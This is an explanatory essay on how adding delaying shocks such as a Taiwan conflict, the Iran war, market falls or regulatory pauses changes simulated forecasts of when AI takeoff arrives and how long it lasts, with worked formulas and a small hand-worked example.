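# How delaying shocks change forecasts of when AI takeoff arrives and how long it lasts

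## Simulated AI takeoffs and the shocks they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters have no past takeoffs to help them estimate when it will begin and how long it will last, so several research groups have built simulations. These turn guesses about computing power, research and automation into a spread of possible dates.

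The best-known simulations of AI takeoff leave out delaying shocks, which are sudden outside events that stop or slow AI progress for a time. Examples include a war that cuts off the supply of chips or a financial crash that eliminates funding for new data centres. Adding these shocks to a simulation changes some parts of the forecast far more than others.

### How a simulation turns guesses into dates

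The modeller starts with important quantities that nobody knows well. These include how fast the leading company's compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models) will grow, how much better a model must become before it can do all of a company's coding, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The modeller gives each quantity a probability distribution instead of a single figure, and makes the distribution wide where there is little evidence.

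The computer then draws one value from each distribution and, holding those values fixed, works forward through time in small steps. At each step it calculates how much research gets done with AI at its current level, and raises that level accordingly. The arrival date is the date on which the simulated AI reaches a capability milestone that the modeller chose in advance. The takeoff duration is the time from then until the AI reaches a second milestone, which marks the end of takeoff. One pass through this procedure is a run, or one simulated future.

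A single run is of little use to a forecaster, so the computer repeats the procedure thousands of times with fresh draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th earliest arrival date is the forecast's 10th percentile, the 5,000th is its median and the 9,000th is its 90th percentile. The forecast chance of a fast takeoff is the share of runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year.

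Some runs take a century or more to reach the milestone, or never reach it. A modeller can count them as very late arrivals, or drop them and report percentiles for the rest. Dropping them makes the late end of the forecast look earlier than it is, so it is worth checking whether either of two published tables does this before comparing them.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published an early and influential model of this kind in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson treats the gap between these two points as a distance, so the duration of takeoff is roughly distance divided by speed.

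Davidson measured the distance between the opening and closing milestones in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Forecasters usually count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The effective compute behind the largest training run is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that the closing milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the opening one, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone drove progress, at an average of half an order of magnitude per year, crossing the four-order gap would take eight years.

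The full simulation adds feedback, with software and hardware improving faster as AI automates more of the research on them. With every input at its best guess, this shortens takeoff to about five years. When the inputs are drawn at random, the median takeoff falls further, to about three years.

That last drop is possible even though the random draws centre on the same best guesses, because the median of many runs need not match the run with median inputs. Part of the explanation is that some combinations of draws cannot occur. If fully capable AI needs little compute, the gap between it and the 20% mark cannot be large, so the typical random draw has a smaller gap than the best guess of about 3.3 factors of ten. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which speeds up takeoff further.

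In Davidson's runs that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th. His median date for full automation was 2043. These figures are now outdated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post that introduced a newer simulation, notes that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that his model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The limitations Davidson lists include leaving out the lag between developing AI and deploying it, and "other delays", which he does not elaborate on.

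### The AI Futures Model

The newer simulation comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. The two differ in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third stage ends with superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Top-expert-dominating AI, a milestone within the third stage, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all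 cognitive tasks.

Inside each run the same loop goes round. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. That coding labour, together with the compute set aside for experiments, determines how many experiments the company gets through. Labour and compute can only partly stand in for each other here, so a company with unlimited AI programmers still has to wait for chips. Experiments multiplied by research taste give research effort, and research effort improves the software:

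growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β sets how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a company whose software has become ten times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same pace. The better software then raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Whether takeoff is fast depends largely on whether research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh β. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, it does in 38% of runs, which means that improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving, so progress also depends on growing compute. Some runs reach superintelligence within months of the superhuman AI researcher.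 In others the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute grows further. A chip shortage would presumably delay these slower runs the most.

Few models forecast both when takeoff arrives and how long it lasts. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives arrival dates but not takeoff durations, because it does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulate only what follows the automation of AI research, and they hold compute constant. They find a roughly 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress then happens within one year. A shock can hit before or during takeoff, so studying shocks requires a model that forecasts both arrival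 and duration.

### The forecasts of December 2025 and November 2026

In December 2025 Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th of 2085. The model with his parameters gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* records that he moved both dates later, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

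Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction, toward a faster takeoff. The model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% for under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected the automated coder sooner, with a median of late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028.

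*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the medians had moved even earlier by August 2026. Lifland's 90th percentile also moved earlier, by about fourteen years, but was still in 2070.

| Forecast for the automated coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
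| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

All four rows are skewed toward later dates. In Lifland's August forecast, the median is less than three years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than forty years after the median. The runs that arrive long after the median form the right tail. Uncertainty about the inputs is enough to make this tail long, even without adding a war or a crash. METR points to one parameter in the original model, which governs whether AI systems' progress on longer tasks speeds up. Changing that parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

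The November 2026 forecast was a much sharper change. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large that soon.

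They then took their existing simulation runs and kept only those that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. In these runs, the median arrival of the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match an estimate for May 2026 as well made the date later, and several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all concluded that the superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

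Others think this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured the automation of AI research, so its findings are no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines expect a bottleneck at that point, for example in collecting data from other fields. If they are right, the error is mostly in how long takeoff lasts, and the forecast arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher could still be about right.

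### Smooth inputs

Neither Davidson's model nor the AI Futures Model includes events that happen on a particular day. In Davidson's model, spending on research and training rises along a path, and growth equations turn it into better software and hardware. In the AI Futures Model, compute and human labour are time series that the modellers project in advance. These projections allow for a gradual slowdown in compute growth, which the modellers think may well happen as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy.

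The random draws do not account for shocks, because they are made at the start of a run and stay fixed. An unlucky draw for β makes software research slow throughout. A shock interrupts a future that was otherwise going quickly, and it may fall entirely before takeoff or entirely within it. Widening the distributions would lengthen the right tail, but it could not reproduce such an interruption.

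Before adding shocks to a baseline forecast, a forecaster also has to know whether it already includes some. For the December 2025 forecasts, this is unclear. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the project's supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters had given the matter little thought and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. From August 2026, their forecasts were explicitly conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they again assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. These later forecasts are better baselines, because adding shocks to the December figures risks counting some delays twice. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes forecasters for leaving out such events and seldom saying so, which was a fair criticism of these forecasts until August.

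A modeller can add shocks to a finished simulation without rebuilding it, by moving the two dates in each run. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's modellers, adjusted completed runs in a similar way. He thought the model made very long takeoffs too common because it leaves out the automation of hardware research, so he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also worried about hidden bottlenecks, so he gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months.

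### Delaying shocks and the shock rate

To do that, the modeller needs to know when shocks occur. The simplest assumption is a constant shock rate, meaning that the expected number of delaying shocks is the same every year and a shock in one period doesn't change the chance of a shock in another. Real wars and crashes don't fit this assumption neatly, but it needs only one number and gives a short formula for the chance that no shock occurs in T years.

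Cut the T years into n equal slices, each so short that two shocks in one slice are out of the question. The expected number of shocks over the whole period is rate × T, so the chance of a shock in any one slice is about (rate × T) ÷ n, and the chance of none in that slice is 1 − (rate × T) ÷ n. The slices are independent, so the chance of getting through all of them is the product:

(1 − (rate × T) ÷ n)^n

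As the slices get shorter and n grows, this expression settles on a fixed value:

chance of no shock in T years = e^(−rate × T)

where e is the constant 2.718. A case in which rate × T equals 1, so that the period contains one expected shock, shows how quickly it settles. With 12 slices the product is 35.2%, with 365 slices it is 36.7%, and the formula gives 36.8%. So in a period as long as the average gap between shocks, more than a third of runs escape without any. The expected number is still one, because other runs suffer two or three.

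The chance that a run sees no shock depends on the shock rate multiplied by T, the time the run takes to reach its milestone. About 90% of runs see no shock when rate × T is 0.1, but only 5% do when it is 3. At any given rate, a run that takes forty years is therefore much more likely to include a shock than one that reaches its milestone next year.

A modeller can also use the formula to place shocks in a simulation. The modeller draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets the waiting time until the next shock to −ln(U) ÷ rate, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the waiting time ends before the run reaches its final milestone, the shock occurs. The modeller then delays the remaining milestones and draws again for the next shock.

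### The running example

A real model has dozens of inputs, which makes it hard to see why a shock had the effect it did. The example below uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand.

| Part of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Years until the opening milestone, in ten equally likely runs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 15, 25 and 40 |
| Takeoff duration | half a year (30% chance), 2 years (30%) or 6 years (40%) |
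| Shock rate | 5% a year, or one shock every twenty years on average |
| Effect of a shock | all progress stops for 4 years |

The ten arrival times get further apart as they get later, as in the published forecasts. The takeoff durations match the shares Lifland gave in December 2025, with 30% of takeoffs lasting less than one year and 60% less than three. In the example, a takeoff is fast if it lasts less than a year, so only the half-year takeoffs qualify.

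As a simplification, the odds of each of the three takeoff durations are the same in every run, whether takeoff starts after one year or forty. In the AI Futures Model, early arrivals tend to go with fast takeoffs because some of the same parameters drive both. Kokotajlo doubts that this link holds and partly suspects the reverse, that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then. The example includes neither link, so any change in the odds of a fast takeoff comes from the shocks alone.

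## Choosing which shocks to add, how often they come and how long they last

The running example has only one kind of shock. A forecaster who wants realistic estimates has to consider each kind separately, because a war over Taiwan, a stock-market crash and a failed safety test differ in how often they happen, how long they last and whether they slow AI.

### What the baseline already counts

Some baseline forecasts already allow for shocks, so adding a shock can count the same delay twice. The easiest way to avoid this is to start from a conditional forecast, which names the events it leaves out. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast excludes wars, crashes and political halts, whereas the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues excludes only substantial deliberate slowdowns. A treaty that halts training is a deliberate slowdown, so a modeller can add its full delay to the November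 forecast. An invasion of Taiwan isn't, so the forecasters may already have allowed for one. Any double counting can't be large, though, because a forecast centred on 2027 leaves little time for an invasion to happen first.

Forecasters also lengthen a model's output by hand to allow for things the model leaves out. The timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* ended with a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and macroeconomics, but didn't break down its size. A modeller who misses such an adjustment can count shocks twice. In the running example, shocks come at a rate of 5% a year and each causes a four-year delay, so a run that needs ten years of uninterrupted progress has half a shock on average and arrives two years late. A forecaster who writes down twelve years has therefore already allowed for shocks. If a modeller mistakes those twelve years for uninterrupted progress and adds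 shocks again, the run has 0.6 of a shock on average and loses another 2.4 years. It now takes 14.4 years, and the total delay of 4.4 years is more than twice what the shocks justify. To avoid this, the modeller can start from the model's raw output or ask the forecaster how much of the adjustment was for shocks.

A late forecast doesn't necessarily include such an adjustment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. That difference is about as long as the shock in the running example, but much of it had a technical cause. The modellers now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could do all the coding.

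It is harder to tell which shocks are already included in a trend fitted to past data, because nobody labels them. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Suppose the pandemic and the chip shortage that followed had stopped progress for a total of six months in that period. A line through the start and end of the data would then show 5.5 years of progress in six years, and extending it by twelve years would include another year of lost time. A modeller who uses such a trend should add only shocks that are worse or more frequent than those in the data. It isn't obvious that the pandemic slowed AI much, so in this case the correction is probably small. Similarly, the November 2026 forecast rests on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving that autumn, which already includes any drag from the war in Iran that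 began in February.

### From a probability to a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give the probability that something happens by a certain date, whereas a simulation needs a rate per year. The formula for the chance of no shock in T years, e^(−rate × T), also works in reverse. If p is the probability of at least one event in T years, then 1 − p is the probability of none, and taking logarithms gives

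event rate = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

Dividing p by T is a fair approximation when p is small, but it gives too low a rate when p is large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that a once-a-century event has about an 18% chance of happening within twenty years, and that with five such events the chance of at least one is about 63%. Dividing 63% by twenty gives 3.2% a year. The formula gives the correct rate of 5%, the sum of five events at 1% a year each. Division gives less because some twenty-year periods contain more than one event, and the probability counts those periods only once.

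This is the rate of the event, and not every such event will slow AI. The modeller therefore multiplies it by the chance that the event delays the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that any developer has:

shock rate = event rate × chance that the event delays the frontier

If a certain kind of war occurs at a rate of 4% a year and half of those wars delay the frontier, the simulation should draw delaying wars at 2% a year. Multiplying the two assumes that whether one war causes a delay is independent of when the next war occurs.

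### The chance of a conflict over Taiwan

Forecasters worry about Taiwan more than any other single place because of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, describe it as the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI needs. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive told investors that a shortage of chips, not electricity, was holding back AI data centres. A conflict over Taiwan would therefore disrupt the supply of the input that AI companies are shortest of.

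*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the prediction market Manifold, where traders put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports a much lower number, a 1% chance as of December 2025 that China's military would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected older forecasts, including one from six superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table converts all of these to yearly rates, counting the Manifold periods from the start of 2026.

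| Forecast | Event | Probability | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with 100 or more deaths | 14% | 5 years | 3.0% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2035 | 40% | 11.6 years | 4.4% |
| RAND, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 1% | 6 months | 2.0% |
| Manifold | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | 2 years | 12.4% |
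| Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | 4 years | 11.6% |

The two Manifold figures imply similar yearly risks, since 37% over four years is slightly less per year than 22% over two. The higher probability for the longer period therefore doesn't mean that traders expected the danger to grow after 2027.

RAND's rate is a sixth of Manifold's, even though RAND's question is broader. The Manifold markets probably don't count a blockade that stops short of invasion. Traders there mostly bet play money, and the person who posted the 22% figure thought it a bit high and had bet against it. Real-money markets can also be wrong, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note. If an event is priced too high at 5%, correcting the price can take $19 for every dollar bet on the event. When savings earn 5% a year, prices can also be off by about that much per year of waiting, which is more than RAND's entire yearly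 rate. Polls of scholars are even harder to use. In three yearly polls of international relations experts, between 6% and 11% of respondents predicted that China would use force against Taiwan within a year, but the share of people who predict an event may be far from its probability.

About 4% a year would be a defensible middle figure for the rate of conflict. A modeller who can't choose between 2% and 12% can draw a new rate for each run, which gives a different answer from using the average rate in every run. If half the runs have a rate of 2% and half a rate of 12%, the chance of no conflict in ten years is 82% in the first half and 30% in the second, or 56% overall. If every run has the average rate of 7%, the chance is 50%. Varying the rate concentrates the conflicts in the high-rate runs, so more runs have none.

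A constant rate also describes this danger poorly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list several reasons why the risk may be higher around 2027 and 2028. Xi Jinping has ordered China's military to be ready for an invasion by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. However, China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about whether its military is ready. To account for a period of higher risk, a modeller can use one rate up to the end of 2028 and a lower one afterwards.

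People disagree about whether the shock rate should rise as AI improves. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind in AI, cutting off American access to chips would give them another reason to act against Taiwan. Partly for this reason, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their forecast of a severe war by 2042 to 40%. Without such AI progress, they leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If they are right, the shock rate should climb within each run as the simulated AI nears its milestones. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could start for reasons that have little to do with AI, before either government takes advanced AI very seriously. In that case a constant rate is more accurate, and more of the shocks come before takeoff.

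The chance that an invasion would delay the frontier is easier to estimate, because almost any invasion would cut off the supply of chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Even a quick and bloodless takeover would bring sanctions, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list many other ways to lose the output: sabotage by either side, engineers refusing to work, a lack of neon gas, or toolmakers disabling their software from abroad. A chance of 90% seems reasonable. Multiplying it by Manifold's 12% gives a shock rate of about 11% a year, and using RAND's 2% gives 1.8%. The higher rate, for Taiwan alone, is more than double the 5% that the running example uses for shocks of every kind.

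### How long Taiwan's chips would be missing

Published estimates of the damage run from 20 months to about 15 years. They differ so much because they describe different disasters.

The 20-month figure is an estimate of how long other chipmakers would need to catch up with TSMC. It fits a conflict that stops TSMC's production but leaves the rest of the industry working. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced chips, so designers such as Nvidia would move their orders to them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this switch would be so quick. The other factories would have no free capacity, and AI companies would have to outbid phone makers for it. Engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a different manufacturing process and then reduce the share of faulty chips. If the AI industry had already bought up Samsung's capacity by then, designers would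 have nowhere to move their orders.

In *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection*, Morales reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years. The estimate is about phones, but the company that makes the most advanced phone chips also makes AI chips.

The 15-year figure assumes the loss of Taiwan's entire chip industry, through destruction or an embargo. World production would fall to the level of the early 2000s, partly because factories elsewhere depend on Taiwanese materials and parts. Taiwan's factories could be rebuilt for trillions of dollars. Replacing the engineers would take much longer, because much of what they know about getting working chips out of a difficult process isn't written down. AI developers might not face a shortage for the full 15 years, since they could outbid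 most other buyers for the remaining chips. But the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, which did 92% of leading-edge manufacturing in 2019.

The length of a chip outage also depends on when the conflict happens. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but some still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that assembles finished chips into a working unit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A simulation could therefore draw long outages for conflicts before 2030 and shorter ones for conflicts in the late 2030s.

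To use these figures in a simulation, one can fit a probability distribution to them, such as a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If the 10th percentile is 20 months and the 90th is 15 years, the median is 5 years (the square root of 1.67 × 15), and the mean is a little over 7 years because a few draws are very long. These durations are for a chip outage. The delay to AI could be quite different, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

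### The war in Iran

The war in Iran is a useful test of the assumption that wars delay AI. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published in April, considers what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

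Energy looked like the most dangerous channel, but Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by roughly 70%. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI chips and memory, get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. But TSMC spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and more than half its revenue was left as operating profit. Governments might have to ration electricity in a severe shortage, though they would probably cut off other industries first.

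The Gulf also supplies around a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. Here too, chipmakers can pay more than other buyers, and South Korea said it had enough in reserve to last through June.

Data centres have thinner margins than chip factories. Those already built would keep running, since most of the cost is in the chips and buildings, but a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia. American data centres were largely insulated because the United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up the domestic price.

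The risk was more direct in the Gulf. Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon and Oracle, and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that might eventually draw five gigawatts. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and companies that give up on the Gulf can build elsewhere. Gulf investment would be harder to replace, and Epoch AI thought losing it might be the most important direct effect. But it estimated that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while the whole industry's capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion.

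Epoch AI concluded that, barring a dramatic escalation, even a long closure would not have a huge effect on the AI industry. It warned that a wider economic slump could do damage that its analysis didn't cover.

Events since then have been consistent with that conclusion. In late October a truce was holding, and *Iran Truce Odds Dip to 84.5% Before US Vote* (Silva Santos, 2026) reported that traders gave an 84.5% chance of no American strike on Iran before the midterm elections. Oil was still expensive, at about $110 a barrel. Anthropic, which had been seeking money from Gulf investors, went public in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) put its valuation at $1.3 trillion. That same month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

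The war may still have slowed AI progress, and the effect of cancelling a data centre in April 2026 would not be visible by November, because the data centre would not have been ready by then anyway. But a modeller who had assumed that any major war stops AI for several years would have been badly wrong. A war's closeness to the chip supply seems to matter more than its size, so the chance of delaying the frontier might be 90% for an invasion of Taiwan and below 10% for a war like this one.

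### Shocks that stop one developer

Some shocks are real enough for the company or country they hit but leave the frontier where it was. The arrival date in most simulations is the date on which the leading developer reaches a milestone, so a setback for anyone else changes nothing. A setback for the leader counts only until the runner-up catches up:

lost time at the frontier = the shorter of the leader's delay and its lead

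If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If it stops for a year, a rival passes it after three months, so the frontier is delayed by only three months. This assumes that the rival doesn't speed up or slow down in response.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that it matched Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on one index of capabilities and was slightly behind on another. OpenAI lost a month or two on a release, and rivals kept publishing in the meantime. It may have lost even less research time, because a company can keep using a model internally without selling it. In a simulation of the frontier, the lost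 time from this shock is about zero.

Anthropic's own delay is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic may well be the leader. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that the company put off training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. A delay at Anthropic alone sets the frontier back by six weeks at most. A wait imposed on every American developer would also hold back Anthropic's nearest rivals, so its effect would depend on the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near long enough for the United States to do this alone.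 By the same reasoning, a forecaster who includes a multi-year halt brought about by American politics should also assume an agreement with China.

The United States slowed China's AI developers with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to these chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that earlier controls had left Chinese companies short of chips, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model because it lacked computing power.

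This is a delaying shock, possibly a long one, in a forecast of when Chinese companies reach a milestone, but it doesn't directly affect a forecast of the frontier as long as American companies lead. It could still affect the frontier indirectly, because a longer American lead leaves more room for a deliberate slowdown in the United States.

A fall in share prices differs from these other shocks because it affects all the leading developers at once. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) covers a week in early November when the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came out the same week. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that later that month the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. AI systems kept producing major mathematical proofs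 during this period, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's share sale also went ahead, but it failed to calm the market.

The fall in shares had not visibly slowed progress at the AI frontier by the end of November, but it is too early to rule out a slowdown. A financial shock slows progress by leading companies not to build data centres, so the effect appears only when those data centres would have opened. A modeller needs to know how often AI spending collapses, which is surely less often than AI shares fall. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon pay for much of the spending with cash from their other businesses, so share prices can drop a long way before construction stops.

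### Adding up the derailments

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a full list of shocks. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. To estimate the chance of it arriving by 2043, they multiplied ten probabilities. Five are for technical and industrial steps, such as inventing the algorithms and building enough chip factories, and these multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding shocks, which they call derailments.

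| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Equivalent yearly rate | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 0.3% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 4.9% | 72% |

The third column applies the conversion formula over twenty years. Because the probabilities of avoiding separate events multiply, the five rates can be added, giving a total of 4.9%. By coincidence, this is close to the 5% used in the running example.

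Using this 4.9% as a shock rate in a simulation would be a mistake, because it combines the chance that a shock happens with the chance that the shock delays AGI past 2042. The war figure multiplies a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that the war causes such a delay, which gives 30%. The depression figure starts from one technology-slowing depression in about two hundred years of American history, or a 10% chance in twenty years, and halves that to get 5%. The 75% and the one-half both depend on how long the delay is and how close to 2042 AGI would have arrived anyway.

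A delay of a few years is different from a failure to arrive. In the last column of the table, which extends the period to 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% to 72%, even though the period is nearly four times as long and would contain far more wars and depressions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that a war or pandemic could delay AGI for decades and still leave time for it before 2100.

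The running example also shows this with a deadline. Eight of its ten runs reach the opening milestone within twenty years. If every run is halted for four years, the last of those eight arrives in year 19 instead of year 15, so all eight still meet the deadline. Multiplying by 38% would have left only three. A simulation that moves dates avoids this error because it records each run's delay and applies the deadline only at the end.

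Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated most delays as failures because they thought that if AGI came by 2043 at all, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past 2043. They also advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. By that advice, the figures are too high to use unchanged with forecasts made in 2026.

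When *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the estimate was needlessly conjunctive, because it required success at every step when a large success at one could make up for a shortfall at another. The reply was that each probability already assumed success at the earlier steps. That answers part of the objection, but it makes the derailment probabilities harder to estimate, because they must apply to a world in which everything else has gone well. Another reader noted that if the world has massively expanded chip production, Taiwan probably matters much less than it does today, and a 30% chance of derailment by war looks too high. One author conceded that they might have anchored too much on today's distribution of factories.

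The depression figure has the same weakness. One reader found no sign that past financial crises had slowed the growth of AI models, and put the chance that a crisis derails AGI at about one in ten, whereas the paper puts it at one in two. If the chance of a depression is 0.5% a year, the reader's estimate lowers the shock rate from 0.25% to 0.05% a year, or one delay every two thousand years. At either rate, depressions change a forecast for the next two decades very little, so a modeller short of time could leave them out.

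A reader also proposed dropping regulation from the list when a forecast is meant to warn people what will happen if nobody acts. That seems right for a forecast that informs a government, since the government is choosing whether to impose the halt. For an investor or a company planning around a likely date, regulation belongs in the simulation with the other shocks.

The same reader objected that the framework includes derailments but no "rerailments", extreme events that put a late AGI back on schedule, such as an international race or an investment boom. Giving three of these a 5% chance each would raise the estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. The estimate is so sensitive because the paper puts 99% of its probability on worlds where AGI is behind schedule, so even a small chance of getting those worlds back on schedule adds more than the other 1% can contribute. The imbalance is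 far smaller in a forecast centred on the next few years, but leaving out events that speed AI up would still make every forecast date later.

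## Converting a loss of chips or money into lost time

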